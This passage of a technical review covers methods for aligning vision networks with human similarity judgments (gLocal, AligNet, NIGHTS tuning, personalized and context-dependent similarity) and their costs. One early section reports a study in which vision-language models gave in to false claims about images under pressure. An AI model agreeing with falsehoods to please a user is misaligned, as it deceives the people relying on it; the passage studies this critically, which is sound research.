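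To be useful, an assistant needs to represent the notches itself and recognize that the person is ignoring them, so the result also doesn't imply that a system should weigh features exactly as the person does. An observer who ignored the notches too would correctly infer that the person prefers pink, but couldn't point out the way through.

### The visual cortex and resistance to pressure

A more ambitious claim is that human-like vision is linked to honesty under pressure. In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 12 openly available vision-language models with 256 million to 10 billion parameters. They measured how well each model's image vectors predicted brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. They then made 6,400 false claims about pictures to each model, such as that a visible dog wasn't there, and increased the pressure if the model disagreed.

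Models whose vectors better predicted activity in the early visual cortex, which handles basic properties such as edges and positions, tended to give in less often (a correlation of −0.44). The researchers suggest that an accurate record of what is in the picture helps a model resist false claims.

The evidence for this is weak. A correlation of −0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, and with 12 models it isn't significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.071, one-sided). Another of the researchers' methods gave an interval that just excluded zero, from −0.74 to −0.03. But early visual cortex was one of six sets of brain regions they tested, and the other five showed weaker relationships. For predictions across all the regions, the correlation was −0.26 and far from significant. The researchers also compared each set of regions with each of five kinds of false claim. Only one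 of these 30 comparisons was significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Individual models don't fit the pattern well either. Qwen2-VL-2B matched early visual cortex best and still gave in 73% of the time, while Gemma-3-1B was among the worst matches and gave in only 42% of the time. Two LFM-2-VL models, one about five times as large as the other, had identical rates of agreement before and after the extra pressure. This suggests that the test partly measured a tendency to answer "agree" whatever the picture showed.

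Even a reliable correlation would be weak evidence about feature weights, because the researchers used a fitted comparison, not a zero-shot one. Shah, Singh and colleagues propose settling the causal question by training a model's vision network to match early visual cortex more closely and checking whether the model then gives in less often.

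## Training on human similarity judgments: methods and results

Researchers can bring a network's similarities closer to people's by transforming its vectors, by training the finished network further on human judgments, or by training it on those judgments before anything else. All three methods can raise agreement with people, as expected when the training rewards agreement. It is harder to determine whether the network also gets better at different tasks, and whether any improvement comes from the human judgments or just from the additional training.

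### Transforming the vectors

The simplest method leaves the network alone and fits a linear transformation W to people's odd-one-out choices. In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues first tried what they call the naive version, which makes this quantity as small as possible:

L_global + λ‖W‖²

L_global is the average of −log p, where p is the softmax probability of the choice a person made, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large entries in W.

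The naive transformation made networks agree with people much more, but it damaged them for other purposes. In one large version of CLIP, only 12.2% of ImageNet images kept the same nearest neighbour. Part of the reason is that the penalty favours shrinking a direction in the space to zero if it doesn't help to predict people's choices. THINGS has a single picture of each object, so its triplets contain almost no information about what separates one breed of dog from another.

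The researchers first tried to fix this by penalizing departures from a multiple of the identity matrix I instead. Suppose W has only two entries, one for food and one for the number of petals. Fitting the choices raises the food entry to 2, but the choices don't depend on petals at all. Under the naive penalty, the best petal entry is 0, which erases the feature. Under the new penalty it is 2, so petals keep their original weight relative to food. With the new penalty, the transformation preserved the nearest neighbour of 73.7% of images.

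Their final version, gLocal (for "global" and "local"), also protects neighbours directly. For each ImageNet image i, it turns the cosine similarities s_ij to all the other images into probabilities:

p_ij = e^(s_ij/τ) / Σ_k≠i e^(s_ik/τ)

The temperature τ controls how much of the probability goes to the closest images. If q_ij is the same quantity after the transformation, the local loss is

L_local = −(average over all pairs i ≠ j of p_ij log q_ij)

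This gets large when an image that used to be a close neighbour no longer is. The full objective is then

(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ‖W − aI‖²

where a is the average of the diagonal entries of W, and α sets the balance between agreeing with people and keeping neighbours. With gLocal, 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbour, which is only slightly better than the simpler remedy. The ten directions with the most variance came to resemble those of the naive version, while the other 758 stayed closer to the original network's.

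The table shows results for a large CLIP network, in percent.

| | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS | 46.7 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| Learning from five examples per category | 67.7 | 47.6 | 69.9 |
| Anomaly detection | 90.2 | 92.8 | 95.2 |

In the anomaly detection tests, a program has pictures of only one category, such as cats, and rates each new picture by its distance from the five most similar pictures in that set. The score is the probability that it rates a random anomaly as more unusual than a random new cat picture, so guessing would score 50%.

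gLocal gave up almost none of the agreement with people and improved both of the other scores. The naive transformation lowered few-shot accuracy in all three CLIP networks for which the researchers report it, by 12 to 20 points. But it *improved* anomaly detection in two of them, perhaps because distinguishing a cat from a truck depends on broad categories, which the naive version keeps.

The few-shot gains also depended on how broad the categories were. Averaged over four CLIP networks, gLocal added 4.9 points on a test with 13 very broad categories, in which the test images showed different kinds of things from the training images. It added only 0.1 points on the 100 narrower categories of CIFAR-100, and it lowered the score on textures by 0.3 points. We would expect this if the transformation mainly gives more weight to broad categories.

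For networks trained only on ImageNet, gLocal helped on the tests with very broad categories and had almost no effect on the others. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks don't capture the concepts people use, in which case a linear transformation would have nothing to reweight.

As a control, gLocal was also fitted to triplets whose "correct" answer was always an object people had not chosen. This either left the network unchanged or made it substantially worse at other tasks. So the content of the judgments matters, but the control is weak, because systematically wrong answers could make the network worse even if correct ones didn't improve it. A better control would use the answers of an ordinary network, with no human data.

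### How AligNet works

Fine-tuning, or training a finished network further, can in principle teach it features it lacks. This is difficult with THINGS because its millions of judgments cover only 1,854 pictures. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned two networks directly on the THINGS triplets, the networks overfitted and were nearly always worse than the originals at learning ImageNet categories from one example each.

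AligNet gets around this with simulated judgments on a much larger set of pictures. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the method in November 2025, when *Nature* published the paper. It has five steps:

1. The researchers fit a linear transformation to the vectors of a *teacher*, a large version of SigLIP. They use VICE to estimate how people's answers to each THINGS triplet would be divided, and fit the teacher to those probabilities instead of to single choices. This raises the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%.
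2. They run the teacher on about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and use a standard algorithm, k-means, to sort the transformed vectors into clusters.
3. They draw ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and a third from another.
4. For each triplet, the teacher gives a probability for each of the three possible pairs. These are called soft labels, because they record how close the decision was.
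5. They fine-tune other networks, the *students*, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities.

No person ever judges the ImageNet triplets. All the human information comes from THINGS, by way of the teacher.

The last step minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p:

KL(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum runs over the three pairs. Suppose the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A student that gives each pair one-third has a divergence of 0.27. A student that ranks the pairs correctly but is less sure, at 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, has a divergence of 0.06. A student that reverses the first and last probabilities has a divergence of 1.15. The divergence therefore penalizes the student both for picking the wrong pair and for being too certain or too uncertain about the right one.

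The whole objective is

average KL + λ‖θ − θ*‖²

where θ lists all the student's parameters and θ* their values before fine-tuning. Like the identity penalty in gLocal, the second term discourages the network from discarding what it already knows.

### Agreement with people after AligNet

Muttenthaler and colleagues applied the method to seven of the vision networks they had tested on Levels, including the three sizes of ImageNet classifier. The table gives the networks' average odd-one-out accuracy. The middle column is for UnaligNet, a control that follows the same procedure without the first step, so the teacher never receives human data.

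| | Original | UnaligNet | AligNet | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 41.5% | 48.2% | 61.1% | 67% |
| Levels, coarse | 44.5% | 54.7% | 67.5% | 62% |
| Levels, fine | 51.6% | 57.6% | 60.7% | 66% |
| Levels, class boundary | 86.7% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 89% |

The human reference is the noise ceiling for THINGS and human agreement, which a model can exceed, for Levels.

Fine-tuning also made the networks' coarse scores much more alike, with all seven finishing within three points of one another. The large classifier, ViT-L, rose from the lowest coarse score (35%) to the highest (69%). The gains on fine triplets were smaller, and DINOv1 didn't improve on them at all.

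On THINGS, AligNet improved SigLIP's score by only one point over a linear transformation alone, but improved ViT-L's by 16 points, to 60.8%. This fits the earlier evidence that SigLIP mostly had the right features but weighted them wrongly, and suggests that ViT-L needed changes inside the network.

AligNet also made the networks' uncertainty correspond more closely to how long people took to respond. On coarse triplets, the correlation between the two rose from near zero to between 0.48 and 0.51. Disagreement among the five people who judged each triplet correlated with response times at only 0.33, probably because five votes are a crude measure of how hard a triplet is.

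The improvement carried over to other human data, though unevenly. On the mixed set of photographs that Peterson and colleagues collected, correlations with people's ratings rose from between 0.09 and 0.48 to between 0.66 and 0.71. AligNet clearly helped within the sets of animals and automobiles, but not within fruits, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues think this is because THINGS contains more animals and vehicles. On the small distorted patches in BAPPS, the changes were tiny.

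Most of the changes inside the networks were ones the researchers intended. Images from the same broad category generally moved closer together and away from images in other categories. In the medium-sized classifier, lizards moved away from plants and fruits and towards other animals.

In 2026, Mahner and colleagues separately compared nine networks before and after AligNet. Average odd-one-out accuracy rose from 48.0% to 57.9%, a substantial gain but smaller than in the table. The correlation between predicted and recorded activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex rose from 0.352 to 0.404, although AligNet uses no brain data.

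### Other tasks after AligNet

To test whether the new similarities were useful, Muttenthaler and colleagues froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its vectors. With one labelled example per category, AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. It multiplied DINOv2's accuracy at recognizing pet breeds by 2.7.

BREEDS is a group of four tests built from ImageNet in which the training and test images show different members of the same category. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognize poodles and German shepherds. AligNet improved every network on all four tests.

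Accuracy on the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A rose by 5.6 points on average and by up to 9.5 points. For photographs with added noise or blur, and for drawings and sculptures, the average gains were under two points and the SigLIP networks got slightly worse.

The gains were generally smaller for networks that were already good. SigLIP 2, a stronger successor to SigLIP, still improved in most of the few-shot and BREEDS tests, but on ImageNet-A and the other variations of ImageNet, the effect was negligible or harmful. Among the ImageNet classifiers, however, larger networks gained more. With ten examples per category, the average gain was 2.4 points for the small classifier, 6.3 for the medium and 8.3 for the large.

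### How much of the gain comes from people

UnaligNet isolates the effect of the human judgments because it uses the same teacher and the same kind of training without them. It produced about a third of AligNet's average gain on THINGS and a little under half on coarse triplets, so the human data was responsible for most of the new agreement about broad categories. On fine and class-boundary triplets, however, UnaligNet produced about two-thirds of the gain. This makes sense because THINGS contains little information about differences within a category, and the students could learn those differences from SigLIP itself.

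For one-shot classification, the human data added much less. AligNet beat UnaligNet in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset, a statistically significant advantage, but the gap between them was far smaller than the gap between AligNet and the original networks. Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that the few-shot improvements came largely from the teacher and the way they transferred its knowledge. Triplets drawn completely at random gave much worse results, while triplets chosen with ImageNet's labels worked as well as those chosen with the teacher's clusters.

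The researchers report this control for one-shot classification but not for BREEDS or ImageNet-A, so we don't know how much of the gains on those two came from the human data. Some students did better than the teacher on one of the BREEDS tests, which the researchers take as a hint that the human data was important. The hint is weak, because a student's own earlier training could be enough to put it ahead.

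Part of the BREEDS gains also has a simpler explanation. AligNet's triplets come from the whole ImageNet training set, so the students had already been trained on images of poodles and learned where the teacher placed them relative to other dogs. A network trained from scratch on AligNet's triplets alone did nearly as well as the pretrained students on THINGS and on two of the BREEDS tests, but its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. BREEDS therefore appears to measure something very close to what networks learn from the triplets.

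A further experiment tested what the human data had changed within categories. The researchers found 200 pairs of images, each pair from a single ImageNet category, for which the AligNet and UnaligNet versions of one classifier gave the most different similarities. They asked 49 people how similar the images were in content. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with AligNet's similarities and at −0.12 with UnaligNet's, and every participant gave higher ratings on average to the pairs that were more similar according to AligNet. UnaligNet seemed to separate images by features such as colour and style.

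The result is striking because the THINGS comparisons never include two pictures of the same kind of object. But people were asked to ignore superficial visual features, which favours the network that gives those features less weight. If people had been free to choose what to compare, the gap might have been smaller.

### Fine-tuning on NIGHTS

A network trained on THINGS learns mainly about categories, while NIGHTS, the dataset behind DreamSim, mainly covers pose, layout, colour and the number of objects. In 2024, researchers fine-tuned several general-purpose networks on NIGHTS, including CLIP, DINO and DINOv2, to test whether this helped with tasks other than judging similarity.

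They used a hinge loss, which stops penalizing the network once it gets a triplet right by a large enough margin:

L = max(0, m − (d_rejected − d_chosen))

Here d_chosen is the distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from the reference image to the variation people picked, d_rejected is the distance to the other variation, and the margin m is 0.05. If d_chosen is 0.30 and d_rejected is 0.32, the loss is 0.03. If d_rejected is 0.40 instead, the loss is 0 and the triplet no longer affects training. Unlike AligNet's soft labels, this loss treats every judgment as equally certain, which is reasonable because NIGHTS contains only unanimous judgments.

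The researchers didn't retrain all the parameters. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns a small correction to some of the network's matrices. For tasks that depend on where things are in an image, they also trained on the average of the vectors for individual patches, so that the judgments would affect those vectors too. They then compared the tuned networks with the originals:

| Task | Comparisons in which tuning helped |
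|---|---|
| Dividing an image into labelled regions | 16 of 20 |
| Estimating how far away things are | 27 of 36 |
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 |

The counting result is the most consistent. The counting method found the most similar images with known counts, so it depended directly on the network's similarities. Many NIGHTS triplets differ in the number of objects, and people presumably took this into account. But the gains extended to scenes with tens or hundreds of objects, which NIGHTS doesn't contain.

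Tuning also helped the networks match customers' photographs of clothes to shop photographs of the same item. In another test, a vision-language model classified a new image using three similar labelled images, picked by a network, as examples. The model was more accurate when the network had been tuned, even on medical images.

The tuned networks were mostly worse than the originals at classifying images from standard collections of natural photographs, and results on specialized images such as satellite pictures were mixed. A likely reason is that training on NIGHTS rewards a network for placing images with the same pose and colours close together, even when they show different breeds of dog or species of flower. With more tuning, performance on the clothing task rose quickly, then declined after about 1,000 training steps, though it stayed above the original level.

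To test whether the kind of judgment mattered, the researchers repeated the training with the same number of triplets from each of three other sources: BAPPS, THINGS, and a set made from ImageNet by pairing two images from one category with one from another. NIGHTS helped most with counting, clothing, regions and depth. For counting and clothing, THINGS made the networks worse overall, and BAPPS and the ImageNet triplets had little effect. The ImageNet triplets are a useful control because they show that additional training on triplets isn't enough by itself.

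The advantage of NIGHTS over THINGS in this comparison may depend on the tasks and the training method, so it does not show that judgments about pose and layout are generally better than judgments about categories. Three of the four tasks that NIGHTS helped with depend on the number or position of objects, which THINGS judgments hardly cover. The comparison also applied the same loss to every dataset, without preserving which images the network already placed close together. Direct training on THINGS also did harm in the AligNet experiments, whereas gLocal and AligNet, which preserve what the network has already learned, produced gains with the same judgments.

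The comparison also isolates the contribution of human judgments less well than UnaligNet does. A closer control would keep the NIGHTS images but replace the human choices with those of an untuned network. Before tuning, DreamSim's combination of three networks already agreed with people on about 91% of these triplets, so most of the labels would stay the same. The gains might depend on the 9% that would change, or they might come mostly from training on images that differ in pose and number, whether people or a network judge them.

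### Using the judgments first

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beginning with You*, reversed the usual order by training on human judgments first. They trained the image half of a small CLIP model on NIGHTS, starting from random parameters, and then trained the whole model on 15 million captioned images. The first stage took about 3 GPU-hours and the second about 3,800. They call the method perceptual initialization because the human judgments set the starting point for ordinary training.

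On 23 of 29 tests, this model classified images more accurately than one that skipped the first stage. It did worse on five and tied on one. Accuracy rose from 15.1% to 18.9% on ImageNet, and from 58.6% to 73.2% on a collection of ten common objects and animals. The model was also better at matching pictures with captions.

These gains are large for a first stage that needs so few resources, but there are reasons for caution. Both models were weak compared with another system Hu and colleagues mention, which reaches 85.2% on ImageNet. On some of the 29 tests, both models scored close to chance. For example, they recognized about 12% of handwritten digits, where guessing would get 10%. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that an unusual set of random starting parameters can shift ImageNet accuracy by several points, but they give only one result for each model, so part of the 3.8-point gain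 could be luck.

Even if the gain is real, the experiment doesn't show that it came from human judgments, because the comparison model had no first stage. A fairer comparison model would have been trained for just as long on the same images, but with choices made by a computer or with people's choices shuffled.

Hu and colleagues also tried the usual order, fine-tuning their ordinary model on NIGHTS after it had learned from captions. It then agreed with people on 91% of the held-out NIGHTS triplets, but the share of pictures for which it ranked a correct caption first fell from 14.2% to 1.3%. They conclude that human judgments are most useful at the beginning of training.

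That conclusion is too general. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of written labels. Fine-tuning moved the image vectors but left the text half of the model fixed, so the two halves no longer matched. The earlier NIGHTS experiments mostly compared images with each other or trained a new output layer on the tuned vectors, so they didn't depend on this match. The collapse shows that fine-tuning only one half of a two-part model is risky, but a penalty on moving the vectors, like those in gLocal and AligNet, might have prevented the collapse.

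### Other kinds of judgment

*Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) extended fine-tuning to people's judgments of social similarity between videos. One video network's similarities explained 4.3% of the variance in judgments of held-out videos before fine-tuning and 16.0% afterwards, with a noise ceiling of about 21%. The network recognized actions as well as before. A control that trained on a language model's similarities instead of people's produced a smaller improvement, so the human judgments seem to have added something.

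Fine-tuning on judgments about named aspects also made Wang and colleagues' vision-language model agree better with people on BAPPS and NIGHTS, although it hadn't trained on either. The model also got better at finding images that share a particular attribute or object with a reference image, and roughly equalled the best method trained specifically for that test. Training on judgments about separate aspects may therefore avoid some of the trade-off between THINGS and NIGHTS, because the model doesn't have to use a single set of weights for every purpose.

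Human-aligned networks can also help identify which image a person is seeing from their brain activity. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) took programs that do this and replaced their usual image networks with versions fine-tuned on human similarity judgments, which made the programs up to 21% more accurate. Human judgments might be especially useful for decoding human brain activity, so the result isn't strong evidence that they help with tasks unrelated to people.

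Networks may not need training on similarity judgments to agree with humans about broad categories. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) trained networks to sort images into far broader categories than ImageNet's usual 1,000. These networks matched the similarities derived from THINGS more closely than any of the pretrained networks they were compared with, including versions of DINO and CLIP and many networks trained on much more data. Broad labels still contain human knowledge, but they are much easier to collect than 4.7 million odd-one-out choices. THINGS choices depend mostly on broad categories, so this test favours networks trained on broad labels. Testing the same networks on the fine triplets in Levels would show whether they had lost the smaller distinctions that gLocal and AligNet are designed to preserve.

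## What training on similarity judgments leaves unfixed

AligNet, DreamSim and most methods like them give a network one set of similarities for every person and situation. But the way people weigh features varies with what they are doing and from person to person. Training on similarity judgments also leaves open whether human-like similarities make a network easier to understand, and whether human weights are always worth copying.

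### Weights that change with the situation

*A View From Somewhere* (Andrews, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) mentions a 1987 experiment in which people found snakes and raccoons more similar when they thought of them as pets. An ordinary network can't make this shift because its vectors for a snake and a raccoon are always the same distance apart. Nosofsky's attention weights can account for the shift in people, and Born and colleagues built something similar for networks.

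Their data come from a task in which people saw a query image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. The researchers turned each response into six triplets, each containing the two chosen images and one of the unchosen ones. The model receives a triplet, with the query as context, and has to reject the unchosen image. In one example, the triplet is a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that doesn't use the context rejects the dog, because the other two are vehicles. When the query is a deer, people reject the canoe, and so does the context-sensitive model.

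The model starts with vectors from an existing network and applies a transformation that is the same for every context, scaling the result to length 1. It then computes

s(i, j | c) = x̃_iᵀ A_c x̃_j

where x̃_i and x̃_j are the transformed vectors of two images and A_c is a matrix calculated from the vector of the context image c. If A_c were the identity matrix, this would be ordinary cosine similarity. If the coordinates were simply red and food, the diagonal entries of A_c would act as the weights of those two features. A fire engine might then produce entries of 0.8 and 0.2, and a fruit bowl 0.2 and 0.8. To limit how much the model has to learn, the researchers built each A_c from only 16 or 32 directions in the 768-dimensional space. They also penalized departures from the identity matrix, as in gLocal.

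The AligNet version of DINOv2 was 57.7% accurate with no adjustment, 59.8% with only the fixed transformation, and 68.7% with the context included. Born and colleagues describe the last step as a 15% improvement, which is relative to the 59.8%; the absolute gain is about nine percentage points. The other networks they tested, with and without AligNet training, gained about seven to ten points from the context. AligNet therefore leaves out something that affects people's choices.

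The gain may not come from shifting feature weights, though. In every triplet, the correct answer is the image that the person found less like the query than the other two. A fixed set of similarities could often find it by rejecting the image furthest from the query. The formula can do this. If A_c is ccᵀ, the similarity of two images is the product of their separate similarities to the query. If those are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the products are 0.48, 0.24 and 0.18, so the model pairs the first two images and rejects the third without changing the weight of any feature. The models without context can't use this rule because they aren't given the query. A fixed embedding that uses the rule would be a better baseline.

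Born and colleagues point out that people's judgments also depend on context beyond a single image, including their goals and what they have just seen. Their model includes neither. Instructions in words, like the named aspects Wang and colleagues used, are probably a more practical way to tell a model what matters at the moment.

### People who differ from the average

A model that gives everyone the same answer can't beat the noise ceiling, but a model that knows who is answering can. Andrews and colleagues collected 638,180 odd-one-out judgments of faces and recorded which of 1,645 people made each one. They trained a network to place each face on a set of dimensions. At the same time, it learned a list of numbers between 0 and 1 for each person, showing how much that person cared about each dimension. The similarity of faces i and j for person a is

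sim_a(i, j) = Σ m_ak² x_ik x_jk

where x_ik is the score of face i on dimension k, and m_ak is person a's number for that dimension. On new triplets of the same faces, the personal weights brought accuracy to or above 65.5%, the most that any single set of answers could achieve.

In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted DreamSim to each of eight people. Each person had up to 45 minutes to arrange the same 100 photographs by similarity. The researchers left DreamSim unchanged and learned a weight for each of the 1,792 numbers in its vectors, with a penalty for moving the weights away from 1. They fitted the weights to a person's arrangement of 80 photographs, tested them on the other 20, and repeated this with different splits. The correlation with a person's own judgments rose for all eight people,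 from an average of 0.245 to 0.314.

Part of this gain may not be personal. DreamSim had learned from triplets of images from the same category, and these people were comparing varied scenes, so weights fitted to almost anyone's arrangement might have helped. But some of the gain must be personal, because people with more similar judgments had more similar versions of DreamSim (a correlation of 0.77 across the 28 pairs of people). Even the personal versions explain only about a tenth of the variation in how people ranked the pairs of photographs. And because each version applies a diagonal matrix, it reweights the network's units rather than its features.

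These methods assume that people share the same dimensions and differ only in how much weight they give each one. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) tested this assumption on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. It compared a model with no individual differences, one that let people weigh the shared dimensions differently, and one that also let them reverse or mix those dimensions. Each model was given a sample of judgments from people it hadn't trained on, then predicted the rest of their judgments. The table shows how much the correlation between predicted and actual judgments improved.

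| | Raters | Gain from personal weights | Further gain from allowing reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging faces by apparent personality | 1,682 | 0.039 | 0.002 |
| Rating photographs | 175 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Rating artworks | 553 | 0.123 | 0.021 |
| Rating some of the same artworks, other raters | 129 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

Personal weights were enough for faces. For artworks, raters differed mainly in how much they liked abstract or figurative art, and 28% of raters in the larger sample had the opposite preference from the average. Preferences varied continuously around a single peak rather than forming separate groups, and the average was close enough to zero that many people fell on the other side of zero.

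A reversed weight makes sense for liking but not for similarity, because a distance squares the difference on each feature. Two people with opposite tastes in art can fully agree on which paintings are alike. In the artwork result, an average weight would have the wrong sign for over a quarter of the raters. This is therefore more of a warning about models that learn what people like, such as reward models, than about AligNet.

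The last row of the table comes from university students in Japan and China, who differed from one another much less than the first group of raters did. Higashi showed that the smaller number of raters and ratings doesn't explain this. Culture might, but the two samples also differed in age, recruitment and rating scale. Other evidence on culture is modest. *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities* (2025) found small but noticeable differences between countries in how people rated street scenes. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that vision-language models describe pictures differently in Japanese and English, in ways that resemble differences between East Asian and North American viewers. Training on an English-speaking crowd could weaken such differences, though nobody seems to have checked.

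Knowing someone's background is a poor substitute for sampling their judgments. Andrews and colleagues conclude that people's sociocultural backgrounds influence how they compare faces. But Higashi reanalysed the same judgments and could hardly recover a person's race, region of ancestry, sex or age from their estimated weights. Both findings can be true if groups differ slightly on average and people within each group differ much more. In the artwork data, people's stated interest in art couldn't be recovered from their weights either. That test is the closest these studies come to comparing experts with novices.

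### Whether human-like similarities make features understandable

Researchers often hope that a network with more human-like similarities will also have features that people can understand. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues measured this for six vision transformers with the help of 377 people. Because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, they first used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each of a network's vectors as a mixture of a few directions from a list of thousands. Ideally, each direction stands for one recognizable thing. They then tested the features that contributed most to the network's labels for 559 images.

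For each feature, participants saw an artificial image that activated it as strongly as possible, nine photographs that also activated it strongly, and heat maps showing where. They then clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph. A score of 50 means they clicked on a spot no better than one of average activation, and 100 means they found the strongest spot. Results were broadly similar when other participants described features in words.

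The table shows the clicking scores alongside measures of each network's agreement with people. Those measures come from a shorter paper on the same six networks, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026). The two ViTs are ordinary ImageNet classifiers. ViT-B is the same size as the four general-purpose networks below it, and ViT-S is smaller.

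| | Finding the feature | Agreement on THINGS | Agreement on NIGHTS | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 47.5% | 85.2% | 78.2% |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 50.6% | 83.9% | 78.9% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 41.9% | 86.8% | 84.0% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 43.3% | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 50.7% | 83.5% | 78.2% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 40.8% | 85.1% | 80.0% |

People located ViT-B's features more easily than those of any general-purpose network. They were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, although those were the hardest to locate, so people's confidence is not a reliable measure of how well they understand a network.

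The clicking scores correlated at 0.84 with agreement about broad categories (THINGS) and at −0.41 with agreement about finer detail (NIGHTS). Both figures are uncertain. Correlating the six networks' rankings instead of their scores lowers the 0.84 to 0.77, which is not significant with so few networks. The correlation with the coarse triplets in Levels was 0.71, also not significant. The NIGHTS scores are all within about four points of each other, so the NIGHTS comparison could easily miss a real effect of fine-grained agreement.

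None of the six networks had been fine-tuned on human judgments, so these correlations can't show whether such training helps. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) made a more direct comparison, with 119 people and a version of DINOv2 fine-tuned on NIGHTS.

| | Finding the feature | Agreement on NIGHTS | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 71.2 | 86.8% | 84.0% |
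| DINOv3 | 78.1 | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 tuned on NIGHTS | 86.8 | 95.5% | 77.0% |

Tuning made DINOv2's features much easier to find, even though NIGHTS measures the kind of agreement that seemed not to matter in the other study. One explanation is that tuning raised agreement by far more than the untuned networks differ from one another. Another is that it concentrated the features more in one part of the image. Among the six networks, how concentrated the features were predicted the clicking scores (a correlation of 0.91) even better than agreement on THINGS did. People can click on the right place more easily if a feature responds only to a turtle's eye than if it responds to the whole pond.

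The second explanation would make the result less impressive, because a feature can be easy to locate and still hard to name. Participants in the experiment with the tuned network were asked only where features were, not what they meant. The experiment also had no control network tuned on the same images without human choices, so the human judgments may not have caused the result. The correlations most strongly suggest comparing a network's features before and after training on broad categories, as in AligNet, but nobody has yet run that test.

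### What matching people costs

Tuning on NIGHTS lowered DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy from 84% to 77%, and researchers have found other losses after such tuning. Training on brain recordings also reduces accuracy, but by less. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) fine-tuned several networks to predict the brain activity of people or macaques looking at pictures. They alternated this with ordinary training on ImageNet labels, which continued to reward correct classification. Even so, the accuracy of a small vision transformer fell from 78.3% to 76.9%, while its average noise-corrected correlation with brain recordings rose only from 0.529 to 0.535.

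Four other networks changed in the same directions, and the small transformer lost accuracy with each of the six sets of recordings the researchers used for fine-tuning. The trade-off is therefore consistent, but both effects are small, and other ways of training might avoid it. Losing 1.4 points of accuracy may not matter to someone who wants a better model of the brain, but this training has no benefit for someone who wants a better classifier.

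Matching people's brain activity and matching their judgments can also conflict. Chong and colleagues started with models that predict each person's brain activity and fine-tuned them to match DreamSim's similarities. The models' average correlation with people's own judgments rose from 0.192 to 0.287 with ordinary DreamSim and to 0.377 with the personal versions, but their accuracy at predicting brain activity fell by a relative 7.1% and 9.2%, respectively. In the original recordings, people with more similar brain responses didn't have noticeably more similar judgments. Researchers therefore have to decide which human data they want a model to match.

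### Whether human weights are the right target

A network trained to match human judgments can also learn the mistakes in them. Andrews and colleagues told people to ignore facial expressions when comparing faces, but two of the 22 dimensions that best explained the judgments were smiling and neutral expressions. People apparently couldn't help taking expressions into account. A program that checks passport photographs should give a smile no weight, so copying these judgments would make it worse.

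Other dimensions corresponded to gender, age and ethnicity. Andrews and colleagues wanted to measure how diverse a collection of faces is, and for that it helps to know which differences people notice. But giving these dimensions the same weight as people do would be harmful in a program that has to tell apart two people of the same age, gender and ethnicity.

Models may also detect similarities that people miss. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports a test where one of three images was a known outlier. People found it in 85.6% of cases, while picking the image left out of the pair with the most similar vectors worked over 97% of the time. The paper warns that online workers often rush through such surveys, so careful people would probably do better. Still, a network trained to reproduce every human answer on a task like this would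 learn from wrong answers about one time in seven. Majority votes would remove many careless errors but not errors that most people make.

Colin and colleagues suggest that general-purpose networks may perform so well partly because they have "superhuman" features, which are useful for a task but make little sense to people. If so, making a network more human-like could also remove some of the features that help it perform well. This is speculation, since across their six networks the link between accuracy and how understandable the features were wasn't significant.

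Researchers usually reply that a network doesn't have to copy human judgments in every respect. gLocal and AligNet are designed to preserve a network's finer distinctions. *HumanGuideNet* goes further by leaving the original network unchanged and adding a separate branch trained on both category labels and THINGS judgments. Combining the two sets of features improved the system's ability to learn from a few examples. Similarly, removing the personal weights from Personalized DreamSim restores the original similarities.

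This is a good answer to the worry about losing useful features, but it doesn't settle which parts of human judgment to copy, because similarity data don't come with the mistakes marked. Born and colleagues note that researchers could either build the effects of context into a model or remove them from the human data. Removing them makes sense if the picture a person saw just before distorted their judgment, but not if the person was rightly paying attention to what mattered for the task. To tell these cases apart, researchers need some standard other than the judgments themselves. Category labels can provide one for photographs of animals, but there is no comparable standard for which of two paintings is better.

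If a system keeps its original features, its decisions may still depend mainly on them. Researchers would have to change features in each branch separately to find out which ones affect its answers.
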